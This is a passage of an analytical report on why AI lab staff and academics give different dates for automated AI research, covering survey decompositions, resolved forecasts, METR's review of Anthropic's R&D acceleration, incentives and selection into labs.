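"AI experts" also includes people from both industry and policy, and the published scenario tables do not separate them. If the 27 industry staff had given the rapid scenario an average of 22% and the 25 policy researchers 10%, the combined average would be about 16%, almost exactly the reported figure. Industry staff and economists could therefore differ substantially without the published averages showing it.

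The 27 are not a sample of lab staff either. The team invited research and engineering employees, which fits the definition, but it sent 454 invitations to people at companies with leading models and 1,755 to people at heavily funded AI start-ups. Although the two lists overlapped somewhat, start-up employees may well outnumber lab employees among the 27.

### What the variance decomposition measures

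Karger and colleagues also asked why the economists' own forecasts varied so much. Imagine picking a scenario, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that this economist considers possible in that scenario. Repeating this many times produces a wide spread of growth rates. The decomposition splits the spread according to where it comes from. For growth up to 2030:

| Source of the variation | Share |
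|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% |
| Different growth forecasts for the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Different probabilities for the scenarios | 0.3% |

On this measure, the economists disagree more than 50 times as much about what AI will do to growth as about how fast AI will progress. The AI experts also disagree more about effects, which account for 14.3% of the variation in their forecasts, than about the speed of progress, which accounts for 0.5%. For 2050, the share from effects rises to 31%.

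Economists disagree about AI progress despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist expected rapid progress to raise growth up to 2030 by only about one percentage point. Moving from 6.7% to 20% would then raise expected growth by about 0.13 points, which adds little to the total disagreement. In the decomposition, disagreement about AI counts only to the extent that forecasters think AI affects the outcome.

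In an invented example from the team's explanation of the method, two forecasters give the rapid scenario probabilities of 40% and 10%, and both expect it to raise growth by several percentage points. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are then accounts for 11% of the variation, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for only 3%. The speed of AI progress is more like growth in this example, since hardly anybody thinks that automating AI research would leave it unchanged. The economists' 0.3% therefore can't be applied to the timing gap.

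The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist thinks slow progress is likely and another thinks moderate progress is likely, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as a disagreement about economics. This exaggerates the contrast, but correcting for it probably would not reverse the finding.

Karger and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about AI itself. Both could be right about different people, since Cunningham had in mind a debate that includes forecasts of explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample and scenarios may miss the industry's most extreme expectations. Two people who assume the rapid scenario could still picture very different AI systems, one just past the scenario's threshold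 and the other far beyond it. Karger and colleagues think such differences had a limited effect, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also suspect that the survey's prominent charts of past growth may have pulled the forecasts towards historical rates.

### The same scenarios with computer scientists

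Economists are a poor substitute for academic AI researchers. LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026, with separate results for computer scientists. The growth figures are again medians for 2045–2049, and here the probabilities are medians too.

| | Computer scientists | AI industry and policy | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 51 | 126 | 54 |
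| Probability of the rapid scenario | 15% | 23% | 20% |
| Growth, no assumption | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Growth in the rapid scenario | 5.5% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

The computer scientists' forecasts of the effects of rapid progress were close to those of the AI industry and policy group and well above the economists', but they were the most sceptical of the three groups that rapid progress would happen. If economists are used to represent academics, academics and the AI industry seem to agree about AI's progress and disagree about its consequences. They seem to disagree more about progress than about consequences when computer scientists are used instead.

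That is only a hint about the timing gap. The middle half of the computer scientists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 10% to 25%, compared with 12% to 30% for the industry and policy group, so the groups overlap heavily. The second group includes policy researchers, and most of LEAP's industry members did not work at frontier labs. The growth forecasts for 2030 don't fit the pattern neatly either. Assuming rapid progress, the median computer scientist expected 5.0% growth, compared with 4.0% in the industry and policy group.

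### When opponents choose the questions

In both studies, the organisers chose the conditions, whereas in an adversarial collaboration the people who disagree help work out which evidence would change their minds. They look for cruxes, which *CruxBench* (2026) defines as subquestions whose answers can help people update their beliefs about a larger question efficiently and accurately. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as relevant, because people learn little from an answer they already expect, which is why the pilot's participants learned so little from RE-Bench.

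The best-known example in AI forecasting, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, concerned risk rather than dates. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants proposed cruxes and made conditional forecasts on each. Neither group changed its mind much, despite new information and long exposure to the other side's arguments, according to a summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024).

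The two sides were much closer on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%. This suggests that some of their disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would arrive and cause harm. But the organisers changed the outcome as well as the deadline, so the comparison can't show how much the longer period narrowed the gap. Asking lab staff and academics how likely the same milestone is by 2030, 2040 and 2060 would avoid that problem.

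Forecasters may converge more when they see real results than when they imagine hypothetical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about whether language models help people with laboratory biology. After the forecasters learned the results of a randomised trial and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk spanned a notably narrower range. They received both at once, so some may have moved towards the group's estimates rather than responded to the trial.

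*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the closest thing to an adversarial collaboration on AI timelines, though it includes no survey. In it, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors looked for points on which two opposing camps agree. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Their co-authors, who wrote *AI 2027*, expect progress to accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

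Much of what the two camps agree on applies only before "strong AGI" arrives. Until then, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They think that AI will probably reach the ceiling on existing benchmarks by 2028, but that it will still fail at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. So high benchmark scores in 2028 would not require either camp to change its mind.

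The remaining question is whether and when AI will start to improve itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project called this its biggest disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan. It expected AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and the resulting models to be capable enough to make the other side's arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. It would be useful for both camps to forecast when the loop will start and, separately, how fast AI would be progressing a year later if the loop had started.

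Forecasters would also have to state the conditions they normally leave out. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates on the assumption that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". An academic who allows for regulation, a shortage of chips or a voluntary pause could share every technical expectation behind those dates and still give later ones.

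## Testing whether lab staff have better information

If lab staff expect automated AI research sooner because they know more, they should predict the next few months of AI progress more accurately than academics do, since the models that will set the next records already exist inside their companies. The gap between the two groups' forecast dates should also shrink when a company publishes results that only its staff had seen, because academics would then have the same evidence for an early date.

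No published accuracy score separates lab staff from academics, so nobody has directly tested whether lab staff are more accurate. Forecasts that have come due show that experts often underestimated progress. There is better evidence on how outsiders react when labs' internal results come out. This autumn METR examined Anthropic's internal data and largely confirmed the company's estimate of how much its progress had sped up, which surprised many outsiders.

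### How far ahead lab staff can see

Besides unreleased models, lab staff have access to unpublished evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on this evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of faster progress. Staff can also run models on much larger budgets than outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who loosely put the difference at a factor of 10,000 in computing power.

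Companies seldom say how long they use a model before releasing it, but the dates for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 give one indication. OpenAI announced o3's test results in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025, so its researchers could use it nearly four months before the public could, plus any time they had it before the announcement.

The lead can be much smaller when measured by the models' ability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes scores for several unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, a commenter compared two of them with public models of the same date and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on an index that was rising by 29 points a year. That is about three weeks of progress, but the estimate is rough because it covers only two models and the commenter had to guess how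 they were related to the public ones.

Outsiders also wait for measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that METR publishes a result only once the model is public. Independent judgements of a company's internal evidence take longer. METR's review of what Anthropic's models could do on 15 July came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

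Seeing models a few months early can't explain a gap of several years. In the invented example of a six-year residual gap, a four-month lead would account for only about 6%. Knowing that progress has sped up can explain far more. Suppose an engineer and a professor agree that automated AI research is 12 years away at the old pace. If the engineer has seen internal results showing that the pace has doubled, and expects the faster pace to continue, the engineer's date will be six years earlier than the professor's.

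### Forecasts that have come due

Two sets of forecasts are recent enough to be useful. One is from LEAP's experts, and the other is from the AI Digest, a website about AI developments, which asked 421 people around the start of 2025 what would happen by the end of that year.

| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
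| LEAP experts | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| LEAP experts | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | 10% chance | AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| AI Digest | RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
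| AI Digest | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest | OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest | Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

LEAP's programming forecast looks the worst, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' figure for 2030 almost at once. But that score came from only 15 problems, according to a note under the Forecasting Research Institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 58% could plausibly have got the same score. The forecast was still too low, because the question will be settled by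 the best score, which is already 33%. Some outsiders had expected much faster progress, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

The time horizon question stays open until the end of December. In May, with almost eight months left, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was only 18 minutes short of the expert median. Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the 50% horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025. If the 80% horizon kept up that pace, it would have passed 3.4 hours before the end of May and would exceed ten hours by the end of the year. But in August, Mythos Preview was still the last model on METR's list of results. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models were also getting harder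 to measure.

Even the May figure depends on how METR estimates the time people need. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put Mythos Preview at four hours or more, already beyond the experts' forecast. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a question about the trend would test forecasters more fairly than one about the exact level. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

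The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and it was proved well before 2040, the first date in LEAP's question by which the median expert thought such a success more likely than not. A single event can't show that the 10% forecast for 2027 was wrong, because things with a 10% chance do happen, but it should change how much weight the forecasts get. A forecaster who gave 40% thought the event four times as likely, so a reader who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now give the 40% forecast 80% of the weight.

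When the institute scored forecasts from its 2022 tournament, it found that both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts).

The AI Digest's respondents did better. They were mostly people early in their careers who followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI noted that some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. Lab staff might have avoided this mistake, since it was partly about what the labs would choose to publish.

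Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a 50% time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a more systematic set of forecasts in January 2026. The best model's 50% time horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and that the forecast already looked much too low. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

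Cotra had also given five tasks an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026, and five harder ones a 20% chance. By August, according to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI could clearly do two of the easier tasks and probably a third. It could arguably also do one of the harder ones, which was to write a publishable mathematics paper. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of expectations, but AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. However, the original probabilities imply about four easier tasks and one harder one by the end of December, which is not far from the August count.

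### Optimism can look like knowledge

When progress is faster than expected, people who forecast faster progress score better, whether or not they have private information. A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an outcome counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

In a hypothetical example, a professor, an enthusiast and an insider forecast four milestones for next year. The professor gives each milestone a 30% chance, and the enthusiast gives each 60%. The insider, who has seen internal results, gives 80% to every milestone that will be reached and 20% to every one that won't.

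| Forecaster | Score if three milestones arrive | Score if one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Enthusiast | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Insider | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The enthusiast forecasts more accurately than the professor in a year of fast progress and less accurately in a slow one, without knowing anything about particular milestones. The professor could match the enthusiast by raising every forecast to 60%, but could match the insider only by learning which milestones would arrive. To show that lab staff have private knowledge, a study would therefore have to find that they are better at predicting which milestones will arrive on time and which will be late.

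Forecasts whose outcomes are now known can't show whether lab staff have better information. Experts' median forecasts for programming and mathematics were repeatedly too low, which is a reason to forecast earlier dates for automated AI research, but academics can make that correction using public results alone. The misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because if AI in general improves faster than people expect, forecasts about programming, mathematics and company revenue will tend to be too low together.

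Todd's comparison of 18 months of predictions has the same limitation. Company leaders' predictions were more accurate than those of AI experts or superforecasters, but this could be because the leaders had inside information or because they tend to predict rapid progress and progress was rapid in that period.

The AI Digest survey partly tests whether people who expect advanced AI sooner are better at short-range forecasting. On its five benchmarks, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a difference at least that large 39% of the time. People with early dates did forecast higher benchmark scores, but this neither helped nor hurt their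 accuracy much. Epoch AI did not split the results by employer, so lab staff could have done better or worse than the rest.

Lab staff clearly have private information about revenue, so revenue forecasts show how much such information can help. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which would have removed only $3.2 billion of the median forecast's $14.4 billion shortfall. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, because revenue rose about 4.8-fold in the year. Employees couldn't have looked up that growth in advance, though they might have predicted it better from orders or planned products.

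Forecasters can also predict early dates without inside access. LEAP's superforecasters gave an earlier date for eight-hour software tasks than its experts did, even though only the expert panel includes lab employees.

The institute has said it wants to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters on questions like the programming one. It could then easily compare industry staff with academics, but the panel has few lab employees and, so far, few settled questions. If AI progress beat expectations on a few questions, the more optimistic group would score better, whether or not it had better information.

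### When inside results became public

OpenAI announced o3 while people were answering the AI Digest survey. The model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best had been 2%. The announcement moved the median forecast for the end of 2025 from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it. An OpenAI researcher who had seen the score early therefore had an advantage, which largely disappeared once the score was public. OpenAI's score was also higher than Epoch AI's best result when it tested o3, which was 18.7%.

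METR's investigation of Anthropic is a larger example. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks since October 2025 at 1.9 times the pace of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

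Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders shifted to earlier dates after the report, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This is what we would expect if lab staff have better information, though nobody has measured how much academics changed their forecasts.

The private benchmark scores seem to have added little to what was already public. Mowshowitz notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That increase would bring the date forward by only about nine months, from 7.1 years away to 6.3, for the professor who thinks automated AI research is 12 years away at the old pace. The unpublished evidence may justify a larger change, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative,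 saying it could help competitors.

Anthropic had also told the public much of this already. In August it reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An academic who read only the public statement would have learned nearly the same number, but may not have believed it. If METR's report changed their mind, both distrust of the company and secrecy had contributed to the gap.

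People who see the same internal data don't always agree on its meaning. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The published figures are also open to interpretation. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

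Staff also have direct experience with the models, but it is hard to turn this into reliable numbers. In its review of Anthropic's February survey, METR (2026) warned that it had found it difficult in earlier research to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic staff have since reported informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar figure from the public estimate. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. If AI doubles the overall pace without speeding up the growth of computing power, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate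 to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This suggests that the staff's impressions may be roughly right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

Inside information can also point towards later dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their employees' real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Some difference was likely because real work is messier than benchmark tasks, but a factor of 33 is large enough to delay a forecast by years if the gap doesn't close.

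OpenAI's staff could see how the company's agents were performing before academics could. In September the company reported strong progress towards its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. The tasks its agents can now complete reliably are too short to justify that date on their own, so the forecast also depends on how quickly the company expects the agents to improve.

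## Forecasting method, incentives and who joins a lab

Lab staff and academics who see the same results may use different methods to turn them into a forecast date. Their employers and colleagues may also reward different answers, or the two groups may have disagreed before taking their jobs. A shared task definition removes none of these differences, but each should affect the forecasts in a distinct way.

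### Extending a trend or counting what is missing

The simplest way to forecast a date is to extend a trend. METR's longest 80% time horizon was about 3.1 hours in May. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, it will reach one working month (167 hours) after 5.8 doublings, in July 2028, and ten working years (about 20,000 hours) after 12.7 doublings, in early 2031. Two forecasters who disagree about which of these horizons automated AI research requires would therefore give dates only two and a half years apart, even though one horizon is 120 times as long as the other.

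A forecaster who arrives at the 2040s has to doubt either that the trend will continue or that it is relevant. Somebody who reasons from past technologies might expect the doublings to slow. If each took a year, the ten-year horizon would arrive around the start of 2039. Somebody who looks for missing abilities might accept the trend but deny that it leads to an automated researcher because, for example, METR's tasks don't require an AI system to notice that a line of research is a dead end.

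Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who wrote about AI forecasts for Epoch AI, both know the benchmarks well. In spring 2025, Lifland expected the superhuman coder in about 2030, while Erdil expected AI to automate remote work in about 2045. These are different milestones, but if Lifland is right about what comes next, that difference explains little of the gap. In *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, AI beats people at every cognitive task less than a year after the superhuman coder arrives.

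Erdil doubts that the later steps would follow so quickly. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued that the abilities people find effortless tend to be the hardest for machines, and that better software alone would not set off an explosion, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. The two forecasters could therefore agree on every benchmark score for years ahead and still be decades apart:

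date of automation = date AI masters the benchmarks + time for everything the benchmarks leave out

If Lifland and Erdil both gave 2028 for the first term, the benchmark date, Lifland would be adding about two years to it and Erdil about 17. A survey limited to benchmarks would show no disagreement between them.

If differences in forecasting method explain the timing gap, lab staff and academics should agree about milestones close to current measurements and disagree more about distant ones. LEAP's near-term questions and the interviews about full automation fit that pattern. A stricter test would compare people who use the same method. Professors who extend trends should give about the same dates as engineers who extend trends, and professors and engineers who start from the abilities AI still lacks should also agree with each other.

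LEAP has the data for this test. In the first three waves, experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts, an average of 92 words per answer. On drug discovery, Murphy and colleagues found that the top quarter of experts expected most of the 2040 revenue from newly approved drugs to come from drugs discovered with AI, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. The low forecasters pointed to slow regulatory approval, an argument based on how earlier drugs reached the market. Researchers could classify such explanations by method and then check whether the methods differ by employer.

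Telling participants in the first waves that a baseline they saw has since been corrected could also show who extends trends. Before forecasting what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, they saw a baseline of 2% for November 2024. A later version of the source put that figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast was 18%, nine times the baseline participants saw. After learning of the correction, someone who had expected ninefold growth should raise the forecast to 37%, while someone who reached 18% by thinking about which jobs could use AI would have much less reason to change it.

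Lab staff and academics also draw on different experience. One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what AI was like two and four years ago, and that the arguments they heard then for why it would stall "just turned out to be false". Academics in the same study described a scepticism shaped by decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. The sceptics look unreliable if the record starts in 2020, as do the enthusiasts if it starts in the 1950s. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, because the recent record concerns the methods in use now and the longer one includes more cases in which a promising method stopped working.

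Forecasters' choice of method may still result from their views on automation rather than cause them. People who already expect early automation will find trend lines persuasive, while others will look for reasons to distrust them. If so, comparing only people who use the same method would narrow the gap without explaining what caused it.

### What each side gains from its answer

Incentives could produce a gap between the forecasts of people with identical beliefs. Suppose a professor and a lab executive both see a 25% chance of automated AI research by 2030, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2042. The professor loses three times as much reputation for each year a prediction is too early as for each year it is too late. The executive needs to attract investors and staff, so each year too late does three times as much damage as each year too early.

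The date that minimises a forecaster's expected loss is the one at which:

chance that the milestone has arrived = cost of being too early ÷ (cost of being too early + cost of being too late)

For the professor this is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, so the professor says 2042. For the executive it is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, so the executive says 2030. Their public answers are 12 years apart even though these two invented forecasters hold identical private views. If they answered anonymously and could win prizes for accuracy, both should say 2034.

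Labs now have very large financial stakes. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company whose staff include both "true believers" and "IPO hopefuls", people attracted by its initial public offering. A start-up founder in the interviews said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", so they have to manage investors' expectations. More sceptical interviewees thought this gives labs a reason to overpromise, since they answer to investors rather than reviewers.

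Equity is less likely to distort an engineer's survey answer than a chief executive's essay. One answer among hundreds won't move the share price, so the engineer has almost nothing to gain by exaggerating. But people can come to believe what it suits them to believe, and anonymity doesn't prevent this. Prizes for accuracy might help a little, but a few hundred dollars is small compared with a large shareholding.

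On the academic side, interviewees talked mainly about reputation. A doctoral student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", though the same ideas circulate freely in Silicon Valley. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Peer review reinforces this by rewarding people for finding faults.

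There is less evidence about funding. It was a current lab researcher who said academics can't discuss the subject or "we'll, lose funding or something", while contrasting universities with a workplace where managers encourage such conversations. Another lab researcher confirmed that leaders raise the topic themselves. But an employee who hears early dates from the people who decide on promotions may hesitate to give a late one.

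If incentives account for much of the gap, anonymous staff forecasts should be more moderate than their leaders' public ones. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a poll of Anthropic employees. Over half thought that AI could handle at least four-fifths of their present job by 2030, but a large minority expected less or weren't sure. The minority's answers are hard to reconcile with the company's earlier forecast of Nobel-level AI across most disciplines by early 2027, because three years later such a system should be able to do almost any desk job. Some employees may have jobs that require a person in the room. Still, the answers suggest that many of Anthropic's staff expect slower progress than its official timeline predicts.

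LEAP's executive summary contrasts leaders' forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029 with its panel's expectation of much slower progress. Few of the panel's members work at frontier labs, so its median is weak evidence of what lab staff expect. A better test would randomly assign employees of one company to answer either under their own names or anonymously. The difference between the two groups' forecasts would measure the effect of being named, but not the effect of owning shares.

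Former lab staff are another group to compare, because they no longer have to please the lab's managers. In the interviews, former lab researchers were more divided than current ones about whether the path to automated research was clear. Leaving a lab may move people towards academic views, but only four former researchers were interviewed, so the difference could easily be chance. The former researcher who recalled all those failed objections still found the insiders' experience convincing. Daniel Kokotajlo did not move towards academic caution after leaving OpenAI either, and went on to co-write *AI 2027*.

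Former staff are an imperfect test. Many keep their shares, so they still have a financial interest after they resign. Their views may also influence whether they leave. Someone who has stopped believing in rapid progress may return to a university, and someone alarmed by it may leave to warn the public, so the average former employee could expect either faster or slower progress than those who stayed.

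Some individual views also don't match the person's incentives. Erdil published his case for long timelines the same month he helped launch Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work and would benefit if investors expected automation soon. Forecasters with a motive to exaggerate can also be right. Company leaders had the strongest motive, but their forecasts came closest to what happened over the 18 months that Todd checked.

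### Believers may join first

Lab staff and academics could differ in their forecasts even if working at a lab changed nobody's mind. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 AI researchers, 2,000 expect automated research by 2032 and 8,000 don't. If labs recruit 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, about 56% of their recruits expect automated research by 2032, compared with 20% of the whole population.

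| | Expect it by 2032 | Don't expect it | Share who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a lab | 200 | 160 | 56% |
| Stay at a university | 1,800 | 7,840 | 19% |

The two workplaces now differ by 37 percentage points, although no researcher has changed their opinion. Using a shared definition or making the forecasts anonymous would not change this gap. If selection explains the gap, new employees should also forecast early dates on their first day.

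In interviews, participants at labs told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often move there from academia. Labs also select whom they hire. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), every candidate at Anthropic is asked in a culture interview about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. Anthropic's mission rests on the idea that very powerful AI may come soon, so a candidate who finds that idea silly will probably struggle to give a convincing answer.

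But belief is only one reason to take a job. The same article reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. A lab researcher mentioned colleagues who are "not believers in AGI". The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work has stayed at a university. If money now attracts more recruits than the mission does, the labs' newest staff should forecast later dates than their longest-serving colleagues.

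Anthropic may have few long-serving staff to compare with newcomers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. In Anthropic's poll, 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If half of those who answered had joined within the previous nine months, at least 82% of these newcomers must have expected it, even if all the doubters were among them. The newcomers either arrived with the belief or picked it up within months, so years of watching progress from inside can't be the main reason for the consensus.

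Lab staff could have picked up their views quickly on the job. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) portrays an Anthropic employee who watches AI improve rapidly all day, then spends nights and weekends discussing it with people who are equally absorbed. It contrasts this employee with an average manager, who uses AI as a search engine and to polish emails. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August AI agents did six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked. The same people produced more as they adopted new tools, so hiring does not fully explain the change. The study also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, which is a reason to forecast later dates. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

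Some of the apparent difference between labs and universities could be a difference between San Francisco and everywhere else. Interviewees with links to China and Europe reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion there, and a doctoral student contrasted it with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies mostly want to sell applications. Field and colleagues call this evidence speculative. A survey could check whether location matters by comparing academics at Stanford and Berkeley with lab staff nearby, and lab staff in London with academics there.

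### Following people who change jobs

Researchers could separate the effect of who joins a lab from the effect of working there by collecting forecasts from the same people before and after they join. They would also need to follow a similar group who stayed at universities, since advances in AI change everyone's forecast dates. The median dates below are invented.

| | Before the move | One year later | Change |
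|---|---|---|---|
| Join a lab | 2036 | 2033 | 3 years earlier |
| Stay at a university | 2042 | 2041 | 1 year earlier |

After a year, the forecasts of those who joined a lab and those who stayed differ by eight years, but six of those years were there before anyone joined. Joining a lab accounts for the other two, because those who joined changed their dates by three years and those who stayed changed theirs by one. Selection would therefore account for three-quarters of the gap.

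One forecast from before the move isn't enough to tell whether joining a lab changed someone's views. A professor whose views have been shifting for two years may join a lab because of that shift, and those views would probably have kept shifting at the university. Several earlier forecasts would reveal the trend. It would be better still to compare people who accepted a lab's offer with people who turned one down, because the two groups are more likely to have been similar beforehand.

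The timing of any change would help to identify its cause:

| Explanation | Before joining | After joining | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Similar to university colleagues | Earlier dates soon after seeing internal results | Gradual return as the knowledge goes out of date |
| Incentives | Similar to university colleagues | Earlier dates, especially in public | Return after selling the shares |
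| Selection | Already earlier | Little extra change | Little change |

A difference in forecasting method could fit any of these rows. A person may have extended trends all along or learned to do so from new colleagues, so a study should collect written explanations as well as forecast dates.

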